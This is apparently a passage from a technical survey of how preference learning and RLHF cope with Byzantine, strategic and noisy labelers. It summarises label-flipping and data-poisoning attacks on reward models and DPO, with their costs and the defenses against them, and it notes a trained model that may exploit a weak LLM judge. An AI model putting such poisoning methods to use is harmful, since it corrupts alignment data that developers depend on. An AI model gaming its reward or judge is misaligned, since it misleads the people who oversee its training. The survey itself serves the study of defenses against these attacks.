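
The experiments used a narrower margin, which would be 5 in this example. With 30% of voters always choosing the worse object, the filter reduced the relative error from 46% to 6%. In the most effective attack against the filter, all Byzantine voters followed the same random ranking, which left an error of 23%, compared with 40% for Rank Centrality.

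### Why no method works without an honest majority

Suppose half of the voters answer as if X has weight 3 and Y has weight 1, and the other half answer as if the weights were reversed. X is better if the first half is honest, and Y is better if the second half is. The votes are the same in both cases, so no algorithm can tell which is better.

Datar and colleagues extend this to n objects by giving half of them a high weight and half a low one, then swapping the two halves. An algorithm that was accurate with probability above one half in both cases would sometimes have to produce weights close to both sets, which is impossible because the sets are too far apart. For large n, the relative error in at least one case is (b − 1)/(2b) or more, which is one third when b = 3. If Byzantine voters are in the majority, the surplus ones can give a fixed answer to every question, and the argument holds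 even if the algorithm knows to ignore them.

The breakdown point is therefore one half, and Byzantine Spectral Ranking tolerates any smaller share of adversarial labelers when n is large enough. A majority vote over states that report each other's rewards has the same limit.

The limit can be different for less flexible adversaries. *Adversarial Top-K Ranking* (Suh, Tan and Zhao, 2016) studies adversarial voters who prefer an object exactly as often as an honest voter would reject it. If a share h of the voters are honest, this has the same effect on average as random flips at a rate of 1 − h. A learner that knows h can correct for these voters, and the number of comparisons it needs grows by the same factor as before, 1/(2h − 1)². If h is unknown, the bound for the paper's method grows as 1/(2h − 1)⁴, which raises the factor from 25 to 625 when 60% of voters are honest. The learner can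 still learn from an adversarial majority of this kind if it knows about it, because it can reverse all the answers. Byzantine voters can prevent this correction by being less predictable.

*Rank Aggregation from Pairwise Comparisons in the Presence of Adversarial Corruptions* (Agarwal, Agarwal and colleagues, 2020) studies corrupted comparisons rather than corrupted voters. Datar and colleagues describe its model as one in which some pairs are completely compromised and the rest are clean. This model suits an attacker who takes over all the votes on a few pairs, but it fits dishonest voters badly. If 1% of voters are Byzantine and 100 random voters judge each pair, about 63% of the pairs contain at least one Byzantine vote. A method that treats all those pairs as compromised can rely on only the other 37%, even though 99% of the votes are honest.

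### Using a few trusted ratings

A learner can get past the one-half limit with a small amount of trusted information. In *Avoiding Imposters and Delinquents* (Steinhardt, Valiant and Charikar, 2016), only a share α of the raters must be reliable, and α can be well below one half. The manager, who runs the project, also rates a few items. The aim is to find the share β of all items that the manager would rate highest.

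Reliable raters make up a fraction α of all raters and roughly agree, so they form a group of that size. At most 1/α separate groups can be that large. The manager can compare each group's ratings with a few of their own and choose the group that matches best.

The manager's ratings are necessary. Suppose a fifth of the raters are reliable and they like items 1 and 2. Adversaries can form another group of the same size that copies the reliable ratings but shuffles the items, so that it likes items 3 and 4 instead. With four such groups, there are five equally consistent sets of opinions, and no one can tell from the raters' answers alone which is honest.

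In practice, each rater sees only a few random items, and two raters seldom have an item in common, so the algorithm can't compare them directly. Instead, it fills in a table with a row for each rater and a column for each item, where high entries mark the rater's favorites. It chooses the table that best fits the observed ratings while limiting the *nuclear norm*, the sum of the table's singular values. This favors tables in which many rows are alike, as the rows of reliable raters should be. Each row can also mark only a share β of the items as favorites. Otherwise a spammer who gave half of the items the top rating would have more influence than an honest rater who praised 10% of them.

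The manager then rates some random items. The algorithm averages the rows that agree best with these ratings and converts the result into a set of items. With probability at least 99%, the average quality of this set is within τ of the best possible, provided that

- each rater rates on the order of 1/(βα³τ⁴) items, if there are as many items as raters, and
- the manager rates on the order of log(1/(αβτ))/(βτ²) items.

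Neither number grows with the size of the crowd, but both can be large. With α = β = 20% and τ = 0.1, the manager has to rate about 2,800 items and each rater about six million, ignoring constants. Steinhardt and colleagues think the number of items per rater can probably be reduced. The manager's number is already close to the minimum, which is of order 1/(βτ²), or 500 in this example.

Reliable raters may be harsher or more lenient than the manager, as long as they tend to prefer items the manager considers much better. If each item is either good or bad and a reliable rater agrees with the manager 60% of the time, good items get an average rating only 0.2 higher than bad ones. The guarantee still holds, but the possible loss is three times as large as for raters whose average ratings match the manager's. Removing this increase takes 81 times as many ratings from each rater, because the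 number of ratings needed depends on the fourth power of τ. Reliable raters must also make their mistakes independently.

### Lists of answers and verified data

*Learning from Untrusted Data* (Charikar, Steinhardt and Valiant, 2016) generalizes this approach in two ways. A *list-decodable* learner returns a short list of answers, at least one of which is accurate. A *semi-verified* learner returns a single answer but also receives a few data points known to be uncorrupted.

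Both are possible with a dishonest majority because false data that resemble the honest data do little harm, while false data that differ greatly from them form separate clusters. For example, when the honest data have spread σ around their average, the list contains an estimate within about σ/√α of that average, ignoring constants and logarithms. If 4% of the data are honest (α = 0.04), this distance is about 5σ.

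A learner with a list of candidate answers needs on the order of log(list length) verified points to pick a good one. Conversely, if a method works with k verified points, we can produce a list by running it on many random groups of k untrusted points. If a fraction α of the untrusted points is honest, a group is entirely honest with probability about α^k, so about (1/α)^k groups are enough to include an honest one. With α = 10% and k = 3, the list has about 1,000 answers.

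Zeng and Shen (2023), in *Semi-Verified PAC Learning from the Crowd*, use trusted answers to remove dishonest workers. Suppose 100 workers answer every question, and 20 of them are honest and never make mistakes. If more than 80 workers agree, at least one of them is honest, so their answer is correct. Otherwise, each of the two answers has at least 20 workers behind it. The learner then gets the correct answer from a trusted expert and removes the workers who were wrong, of whom there are at least 20. Four such tests are enough to remove all 80 dishonest workers. Dishonest workers can avoid removal by answering correctly, but then they do no harm.

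The full algorithm learns a rule for classifying new cases. It works even when 80% of workers are dishonest, and the number of trusted answers it uses doesn't grow with the dataset. It also works with comparisons. Honest workers may make mistakes, but the theorem requires their error rate on every question to be below α/16, where α is the fraction of workers who are honest. When 20% are honest, the limit is 1.25%, which is strict for matters of taste.

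### Self-interested labelers

A labeler may also lie to pull the system toward their own preferences, without wanting it to fail. In *Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues (2025) assume that each labeler has their own reward function and wants the trained model to score well on it, while the developers want to maximize the average reward over all labelers. A method is *strategyproof* if no labeler can gain by misreporting their preferences, whatever the others report.

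In one of their examples, rephrased here in terms of chatbot answers, one labeler cares only about brevity and another only about friendliness. Answer A scores 0.5 on both, while answer B scores 0.75 on brevity and 0 on friendliness. The first labeler can get B chosen by pretending to dislike friendliness.

| | Answer A | Answer B |
|---|---|---|
| First labeler's true reward | 0.5 | 0.75 |
| Second labeler's true reward | 0.5 | 0 |
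| True total | 1 | 0.75 |
| First labeler's reported reward | 0 | 0.75 |
| Reported total | 0.5 | 0.75 |

One lying labeler can sometimes do far more damage. Suppose 99 labelers each gain 0.01 from answer A and nothing from B, while the hundredth gains a tiny amount from B. The hundredth labeler claims to care intensely about the number of semicolons in B, which nobody values, and reports a reward of 1. The reported total for B is then 1, compared with 0.99 for A. The attack works because the other labelers' preferences are so weak that one extreme report can outweigh them all.

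Strategyproof methods prevent such lies, but Kleine Buening and colleagues prove that, with k labelers and rewards between 0 and 1, any such method has a worst-case loss of at least (k − 1)/k in average reward, even with unlimited data.

The proof treats RLHF as an election in which the possible answers are candidates. By the Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem, if a deterministic voting rule can elect at least three candidates and is strategyproof, meaning that nobody can gain by lying, it must always elect the favorite of one fixed voter. Gibbard later proved that a strategyproof rule that uses chance must be a random mixture of rules that follow one voter and rules that consider only two fixed candidates.

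Suppose ten friends are choosing a restaurant. Each values a different favorite at 1, the same second choice at 0.99, and every other restaurant at almost nothing. Choosing any one friend's favorite gives an average reward of about 0.1, while the shared second choice gives 0.99. A rule that considers only two fixed restaurants does no better if there are many restaurants and neither of the two is the shared second choice. The loss is therefore about 0.9, or (k − 1)/k with k = 10.

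### Taking the median of the labelers' preferences

Kleine Buening and colleagues avoid this result by assuming the model can adjust each feature of its answers independently. Their method estimates each labeler's coefficients separately and takes the median for each feature. To allow for estimation error, it then chooses the policy with the best worst-case reward over all plausible medians.

Suppose five labelers have coefficients of −2, −1, 1, 2 and 3 for longer answers. The median is 1 and the average is 0.6. If the first labeler reports −100, the average falls to −19, but the median stays at 1. Reporting a positive number could raise the median but not lower it, and the first labeler doesn't want it raised. The independence assumption matters because a labeler might lie about one feature to influence the other if shorter answers were necessarily less friendly.

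With exact coefficients, the method is strategyproof. With n labels per person and d features, a lie can gain on the order of √(d/n), multiplied by a factor for how well that person's data cover all possible policies. If everyone is honest, the loss in average reward is at most of order

√(d/k) + k√(d/n),

where the second term also contains a coverage factor. With ten features and 100 labelers, the first term is about 0.32. The second is 10 if each labeler gives 1,000 labels and falls to 0.32 only at a million labels each, even with a coverage factor of 1.

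The first term also depends on a lemma stating that the median approaches the average as the number of labelers grows. This holds when preferences are spread symmetrically, but not in general. Suppose 70% of labelers have a coefficient of −0.1 for some feature and 30% have a coefficient of 1. The average is 0.23 and the median is −0.1, however many labelers there are. The method then minimizes a feature that it should maximize. If the feature ranges from −1 to 1, the average loss is 0.46.

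*Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* (2026) finds that ordinary RLHF is harder to manipulate when labelers can misreport which option they prefer but not how strongly. In the limit where labelers always choose their preferred option, RLHF approaches a strategyproof rule that decides each issue by a separate vote.

Payments can also encourage honesty. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) describes schemes that elicit truthful answers even when nobody can immediately check them. If a platform has correct answers to some questions, it can pay labelers for accuracy on those. But *Overcoming the Incentive Collapse Paradox* (2026) cites a finding that this becomes very expensive when labelers can copy nearly perfect AI suggestions instead of doing the work, and proposes a payment rule to solve the problem.

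Payments and strategyproof rules may not stop a labeler who wants the system to fail. Taking the median for each feature limits such a labeler's influence, because the median stays within the range of honest values as long as adversarial labelers are a minority.

### When honest labelers disagree

Byzantine Spectral Ranking assumes that all honest voters share the same weights, so an honest minority with different tastes looks like a group of Byzantine voters. In the simulations, the most effective attack on the filter had 30% of voters follow the same unusual ranking, as a minority with a shared preference would. The filter's smaller error in that test means these voters had less influence on the result, which is desirable if they are attackers but suppresses their views if they are honest.

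Real disagreement doesn't always trigger the filter. Datar and colleagues also tested it on 5,000 people's rankings of ten kinds of sushi. Although tastes varied, filtering left the estimated weights unchanged when no attackers were added. This is limited evidence about minorities, because people who differ in many individual ways are harder to mistake for a coordinated group than a minority with shared tastes.

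The theory of list-decodable learning does not distinguish between a minority and an attack. When Charikar and colleagues apply it to a mixture of populations, they treat one as the real data and the rest as fake. The same calculation works for each population, so the list can include an accurate answer for every sufficiently large group, but someone still has to decide how much each group's answer should count.

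Trusted ratings settle this only if the question has a correct answer. Zeng and Shen cite a survey in which more than 60% of respondents wrongly said that Philadelphia is the capital of Pennsylvania. One reliable source is enough to show that they were wrong. But how formal a chatbot should be is a matter of taste, so if the manager's ratings are the trusted ones, the method favors labelers who share the manager's taste and counts everyone else as unreliable.

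## Random and targeted label errors in trained language models

In theory, if preference labels are flipped at random at any rate below 50%, the better answer is still preferred more often on average, and enough data makes up for the errors. An adversary who chooses which labels to flip can do more harm with fewer flips. Most of the proofs assume that rewards are linear in known features, whereas a language model learns its features during training. Experiments on trained models show how well the results apply to them.

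### Swapping labels in a reward model's training data

In *Aligning to Illusions*, Wu (2026) first had fifty people recruited online each compare 20 pairs of chatbot answers. In four cases, the page that asked them to explain their choice instead showed them the answer they had rejected. They failed to notice 91% of the time, an effect psychologists call choice blindness. This suggests that many of the preferences are weak, though it doesn't mean that 91% of labels are wrong.

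Wu then trained two reward models, DeBERTa-v3-base (86 million parameters) and Gemma-2-2B (2 billion), on 160,800 pairs from HH-RLHF after randomly swapping the preferred and rejected answers in up to half of them. Wu measured each model's average margin, the difference in reward between the preferred and rejected answers, on unaltered test pairs. According to a curve fitted to the results, halving this margin takes swaps in 16.3% of the training pairs for DeBERTa and 32.6% for Gemma.

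Random flips multiply an answer's lead over one half by 1 − 2ε. With unlimited data, the margin of a close comparison shrinks by the same factor, so it halves when 25% of labels are flipped. The margins of lopsided comparisons shrink faster. If 95% of people prefer one answer, swapping 16.3% of the labels reduces the margin from 2.94 to 1.41. With unlimited data, the average margin would therefore halve at 25% or earlier. Gemma's figure is higher, but it comes from one pass through a finite dataset, so it need not match this prediction. Wu suggests that larger models may tolerate more errors, but two models that differ in design as well as size are weak evidence for a trend.

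### Why accuracy checks miss the damage

Developers usually test a reward model by its accuracy, or how often it gives the preferred answer the higher reward. When Wu swapped 10% of the labels, DeBERTa's accuracy fell by only 0.9 percentage points. Accuracy does not measure the margin between the two rewards, so it can stay the same while every margin shrinks.

The change in accuracy also doesn't show changes that cancel out. The model trained with 10% of labels swapped ranked 11.3% of test pairs differently from the model trained on the original labels. Since accuracy fell by 0.9 points, about 6% of pairs must have gone from right to wrong and about 5% from wrong to right.

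| Labels swapped | Loss of accuracy | Pairs ranked differently | Right to wrong | Wrong to right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.9 points | 11% | 6% | 5% |
| 30% | 4.5 points | 20% | 12% | 8% |
| 50% | 17.4 points | 44% | 31% | 13% |

Some of the "wrong to right" changes may not be improvements, because the test labels contain errors too. The researchers who built HH-RLHF agreed with its labelers on only about 63% of pairs.

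The changed rankings are more worrying than the smaller margins, which are not always harmful. If all margins shrink by the same factor, a system that picks the highest-scoring answer makes the same choices as before. In RLHF, halving every reward has the same effect as doubling the penalty for moving away from the reference policy, and developers can adjust that penalty.

To test how label errors affect answers, Wu had a language model write 64 answers to each of 200 prompts and had each reward model pick the best one. The reward model trained on the original labels judged the picks. The benefit of picking shrank as the share of swapped labels grew, and it reached zero at 50%, where the labels contain no information. The reward model trained on those labels still gave its picks higher scores when it had more answers to choose from, so its own scores did not reveal the problem. Its scores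 mostly tracked the length of the answers.

Statistical tests detected the corruption even at 10%, but they compared the suspect model with one trained on clean labels, which developers seldom have.

*Beyond Binary Preferences* (2026) also found a gradual decline. Its reward model's score on RewardBench, a standard test, fell from 84.3% to 80.4% when random labels replaced a quarter of the training labels, and to 75.7% when they replaced half. These replacement rates aren't comparable with Wu's rates, because a random label is sometimes correct and the labels here have more than two levels.

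### Checkers that make random mistakes

For programming tasks, the reward usually comes from running tests. Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye (2026), in *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough*, trained the 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 model on 374 short Python problems with three tests each. They used group relative policy optimization (GRPO), in which the model writes a group of programs for each problem and training raises the probability of those that score above the group's average.

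With probability p, the researchers inverted every test result for the group, so passes became failures and failures became passes. They made a new random draw each time the same problem came up. They then scored the trained model on 90 other problems with correct tests.

| Groups inverted | Loss compared with correct tests |
|---|---|
| 5% to 20% | Less than 1 point |
| 25% | 1.4 points |
| 30% | 2.0 points |
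| 40% or more | Much larger |

These are averages over a few training runs. At 20%, the 95% confidence interval runs from a loss of 2.9 points to a gain of 1.8, so the experiment can't rule out a loss of more than one point.

The model can learn from such unreliable tests because inverting a group exactly reverses how each program compares with the group's average. If A is the correct training signal, the average signal is

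(1 − p)A − pA = (1 − 2p)A.

At p = 30%, this is 40% as strong as the correct signal and still points the right way. It is the same factor as for randomly flipped labels. (The equation is only approximate in practice, because GRPO limits the size of each update and the researchers left a penalty for badly formatted answers unchanged.)

Other kinds of error did more harm at the same rate. When the researchers inverted each program's result with a probability of 10%, the best score was 86.4%, compared with 89.1% for inverting whole groups and 90.0% for correct tests. Inverting individual results can change the order within a group, so a bad program may rank above a good one. The 86.4% figure comes from only two runs.

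The researchers also replaced the tests with language models that read each program and predicted whether it would pass. The trained model's score reached 87.1% with a 30-billion-parameter judge. With a 4-billion-parameter judge, it peaked at 70.4% and then fell, while the judge's ratings kept rising. Both judges accepted more than 90% of correct programs, but the smaller one's approval was less reliable. A model that learns to exploit its judge would produce this pattern, but a single run for each judge doesn't prove it.

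Plesner and colleagues warn that their results do not establish a general tolerance for errors. They drew the errors again each time a problem came up, so a model that saw the same problem repeatedly usually got correct feedback on it. They did not test a checker that always makes the same mistake.

### Wrong answers that stay wrong

Zhu and Kang (2026) studied persistent errors in *Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*. Earlier work had reported that a model could learn mathematics almost as well from entirely wrong answers as from correct ones. Zhu and Kang rechecked the supposedly wrong answers and found that at least 16% were correct. After removing these, they trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with different shares of wrong answers. Accuracy was 1.5% lower with 10% wrong answers and 9.8% lower when all were wrong.

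If no attempt in a group matches a wrong stored answer, every attempt scores 0. The reward is not inverted, and GRPO learns nothing from the question because it uses only differences within the group. The harm comes when the model produces the stored wrong answer and is rewarded for it. This happened often here because the wrong answers were ones the same model had given before. The average reward during training was 149% higher than with correct stored answers, so someone watching only the reward would have thought training was going well.

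The two papers' results are compatible, although their titles suggest opposite conclusions. A loss of 1.5% at a 10% error rate is within the uncertainty of Plesner and colleagues' measurements. At 50%, persistent errors may even be less harmful, because half of the questions still have correct answers, whereas randomly inverting half of all groups cancels the signal from the tests.

Zhu and Kang also examined real human errors. They took 600 examples from BIRD, a dataset that pairs questions with database queries, and found and corrected errors in 62% of them. Five models with 32 to 685 billion parameters were 5.7% to 12.1% less accurate when trained on the original data than on the corrected data.

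Algorithms designed for noisy rewards did not help consistently. One corrects for a known error rate, much like the DPO correction described earlier, and it failed in the mathematics experiment even though the researchers gave it the true rate. This correction assumes that errors are independent of the question, but in this experiment the labels were always wrong for some questions and always right for others.

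### How many labels a targeted attack needs

In experiments by Yang and colleagues with 160,000 pairs, a targeted attack on 30% of labels moved the DPO policy about seven times as far from the clean policy as random flips did. The researchers also varied the size of the targeted attack in smaller experiments with 6,000 pairs from each of three datasets. The table gives the KL divergence from the clean policy for DPO without a defense.

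| Labels flipped | Stanford Human Preferences | HH-RLHF | UltraFeedback |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.015 | 0.015 | 0.010 |
| 10% | 0.035 | 0.034 | 0.024 |
| 20% | 0.076 | 0.083 | 0.049 |
| 30% | 0.110 | 0.120 | 0.071 |

In each dataset, flipping 5% of labels moved the policy about a seventh or an eighth as far as flipping 30% did. If the same ratio held in the larger experiment, a targeted attack on roughly 5% of labels would do as much damage as random flips of 30%. This estimate is rough because the smaller experiments measured divergence over two answers per prompt instead of 100.

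Yang, Xu and Lai (2026), in *Efficient Preference Poisoning Attack on Offline RLHF*, give limits on what an attacker can achieve by flipping preference labels in log-linear DPO, where each flip shifts the gradient by a fixed vector. To make training settle on a chosen policy, the attacker needs flips whose vectors add up to a total set by that policy. If feature vectors have length at most 1, each flip's vector has length at most 2β, so a total of length G takes at least G/(2β) flips.

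The limit is tighter when the vectors point in different directions. Suppose each has length at most 1 and the cosine of the angle between any two is at most 0.1. The squared length of the sum of ten vectors is then at most 10 + 0.1 × 90 = 19, so ten flips can't produce a sum longer than about 4.4. But a large dataset will usually contain some pairs with nearly identical feature differences, and then this limit is no better than the simple limit. A defender also has to guess which policy the attacker wants.

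In a test with 50 pairs from Stanford Human Preferences, flipping seven labels moved the trained policy 0.224 away from the one trained on clean labels, measured by adding up differences in probability. The researchers had defined the target by choosing seven flips in advance, so they knew that seven would be enough to reach it. A different target might require many more flips or be unreachable.

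Kusaka, Saito and colleagues (2025), in *Cost-Minimized Label-Flipping Poisoning Attack to LLM Alignment*, show why attacks on large datasets don't necessarily require many flips. When rewards are linear in fixed features, different sets of flips can produce the same reward model. For example, flipping one label on a pair that differs by two correct claims has the same effect as flipping two labels on pairs that differ by one. An attacker can make more of these substitutions when there are more pairs for each feature. Their theory assumes the attacker can change the probability of each label by any amount, but a real attacker can only flip a label or leave it alone.

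An attacker might instead add new comparisons. *Policy Teaching via Data Poisoning in Learning from Human Preferences* (Nika, Nöther and colleagues, 2025) proves upper bounds on how many are needed for RLHF and for DPO. These bounds grow in proportion to the clean dataset. For single-turn chat and a target reward whose coefficient vector has length 1, the RLHF bound is about seven new comparisons for every clean one. That many are enough, but a much smaller attack might also work.

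Nika and colleagues also conclude that DPO resists attacks better than RLHF when the target policy is far from the reference policy. They rely on a lower bound for DPO that subtracts the number of clean comparisons, so it is often negative. With 100,000 clean pairs and a regularization strength of 1, the bound is positive only if the target's coefficients are at least 167 away from the reference's. The comparison is therefore not very informative for large datasets.

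### Attacks on complete language models

Learning a false preference doesn't always change what a model writes. *Adversarial Benchmarks and BenchDoor Attacks* (2026) used DPO to train a Pythia model and a Qwen model on data in which 10% of the pairs favored the attacker's answers. Afterwards, both models preferred the attacker's answer in about 99% of the poisoned training pairs. But on new prompts, the Pythia model gave the kind of answer the attacker wanted only 30% of the time, and the Qwen model 7%.

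One possible reason is that DPO compares two given answers. It can make the attacker's answer more likely than the alternative while both remain less likely than thousands of others. Hillel and colleagues' model, trained on false financial news, shows a similar gap between multiple-choice tests and open questions.

Neither experiment gives a minimum share of bad labels for an attack to work. The result depends on the attacker's goal, how new prompts differ from the poisoned ones, and how the researchers measure success. Earlier attacks had different aims. *Can Small-Scale Data Poisoning Exacerbate Dialect-Linked Biases in Large Language Models?* (2025) describes RankPoison, a 2024 attack that flipped labels to make a model write longer answers without much effect on its other behavior.

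### From linear proofs to neural networks

One of Wu's experiments contradicts what we would expect from the linear theory. Wu flipped 30% of the labels, either on the pairs with the largest margins or on those with the smallest. Flipping the large-margin pairs left most of the reward model's signal intact, while flipping the small-margin pairs nearly destroyed it. In a linear model with coefficients θ, a flip shifts the gradient by a multiple of the feature difference v, and the part of this shift that opposes θ is proportional to the margin θᵀv. Flipping the large-margin pairs should therefore weaken the learned preferences most. Choosing which labels to protect by their margins in a linear model could protect the wrong ones in a neural network.

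Trim-K removes the pairs whose flips could do the most harm. Its proofs don't extend to neural networks, partly because the ranking of pairs can change during training. The loss can also have many minima, so a small change to the gradient may lead training to a very different policy.

Yang and colleagues tested Trim-K on a network with eight hidden units, using fixed features from a language model. After a targeted attack on 30% of 6,000 labels, the divergence from the clean policy was 0.213 for ordinary DPO and 0.297 for Trim-K. Adding a penalty for moving away from the reference policy reduced the divergence to 0.141 for DPO and 0.115 for Trim-K. Recalculating the most dangerous pairs every 500 steps further reduced Trim-K's divergence to 0.106. As in the linear experiment with a targeted attack on 30% of labels, trimming helped only when combined with the penalty.

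With the penalty, knowing the attacker's budget also mattered less. In a linear test on Stanford Human Preferences with 20% of labels flipped, the divergence was 0.074 without a defense and 0.039 with the penalty alone. Adding trimming gave a divergence between 0.036 and 0.039, whether the defender assumed that 1% or 32% of labels were false. The guarantee still requires the assumed budget to be at least as large as the attack.

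The next table summarizes the tests of several methods from earlier sections on neural networks.

| Method | Main assumptions of the proof | Test on neural networks | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correction for a known error rate | Random errors, known rate | Mathematics and database queries, models up to 685 billion parameters | No consistent benefit |
| R3M | Few biased labels, finite set of answers | Llama-2 7B, no added errors | Won slightly more comparisons than DPO |
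| Filtered policy gradient | Linear long-term rewards, varied starting situations | Simulated robots, 1% of episodes corrupted | Learned about as well as without an attack |
| Trim-K with penalty | Log-linear policy, known limit on flips | Network with eight hidden units | Helped against a large attack, not a small one |
| Trimmed likelihood | Linear rewards, good coverage, known ε | None, only a grid world | – |
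| RCDB | Linear rewards, known features, known C | None, only synthetic data | – |

None of these tests checks a theorem directly. The R3M experiment added no errors, so it can't show how the benefit depends on the number of false labels. The robot experiment used neural networks that don't meet the theorem's assumptions. Coverage is also hard to measure for a language model whose features change during training, because the directions the data need to cover change too.
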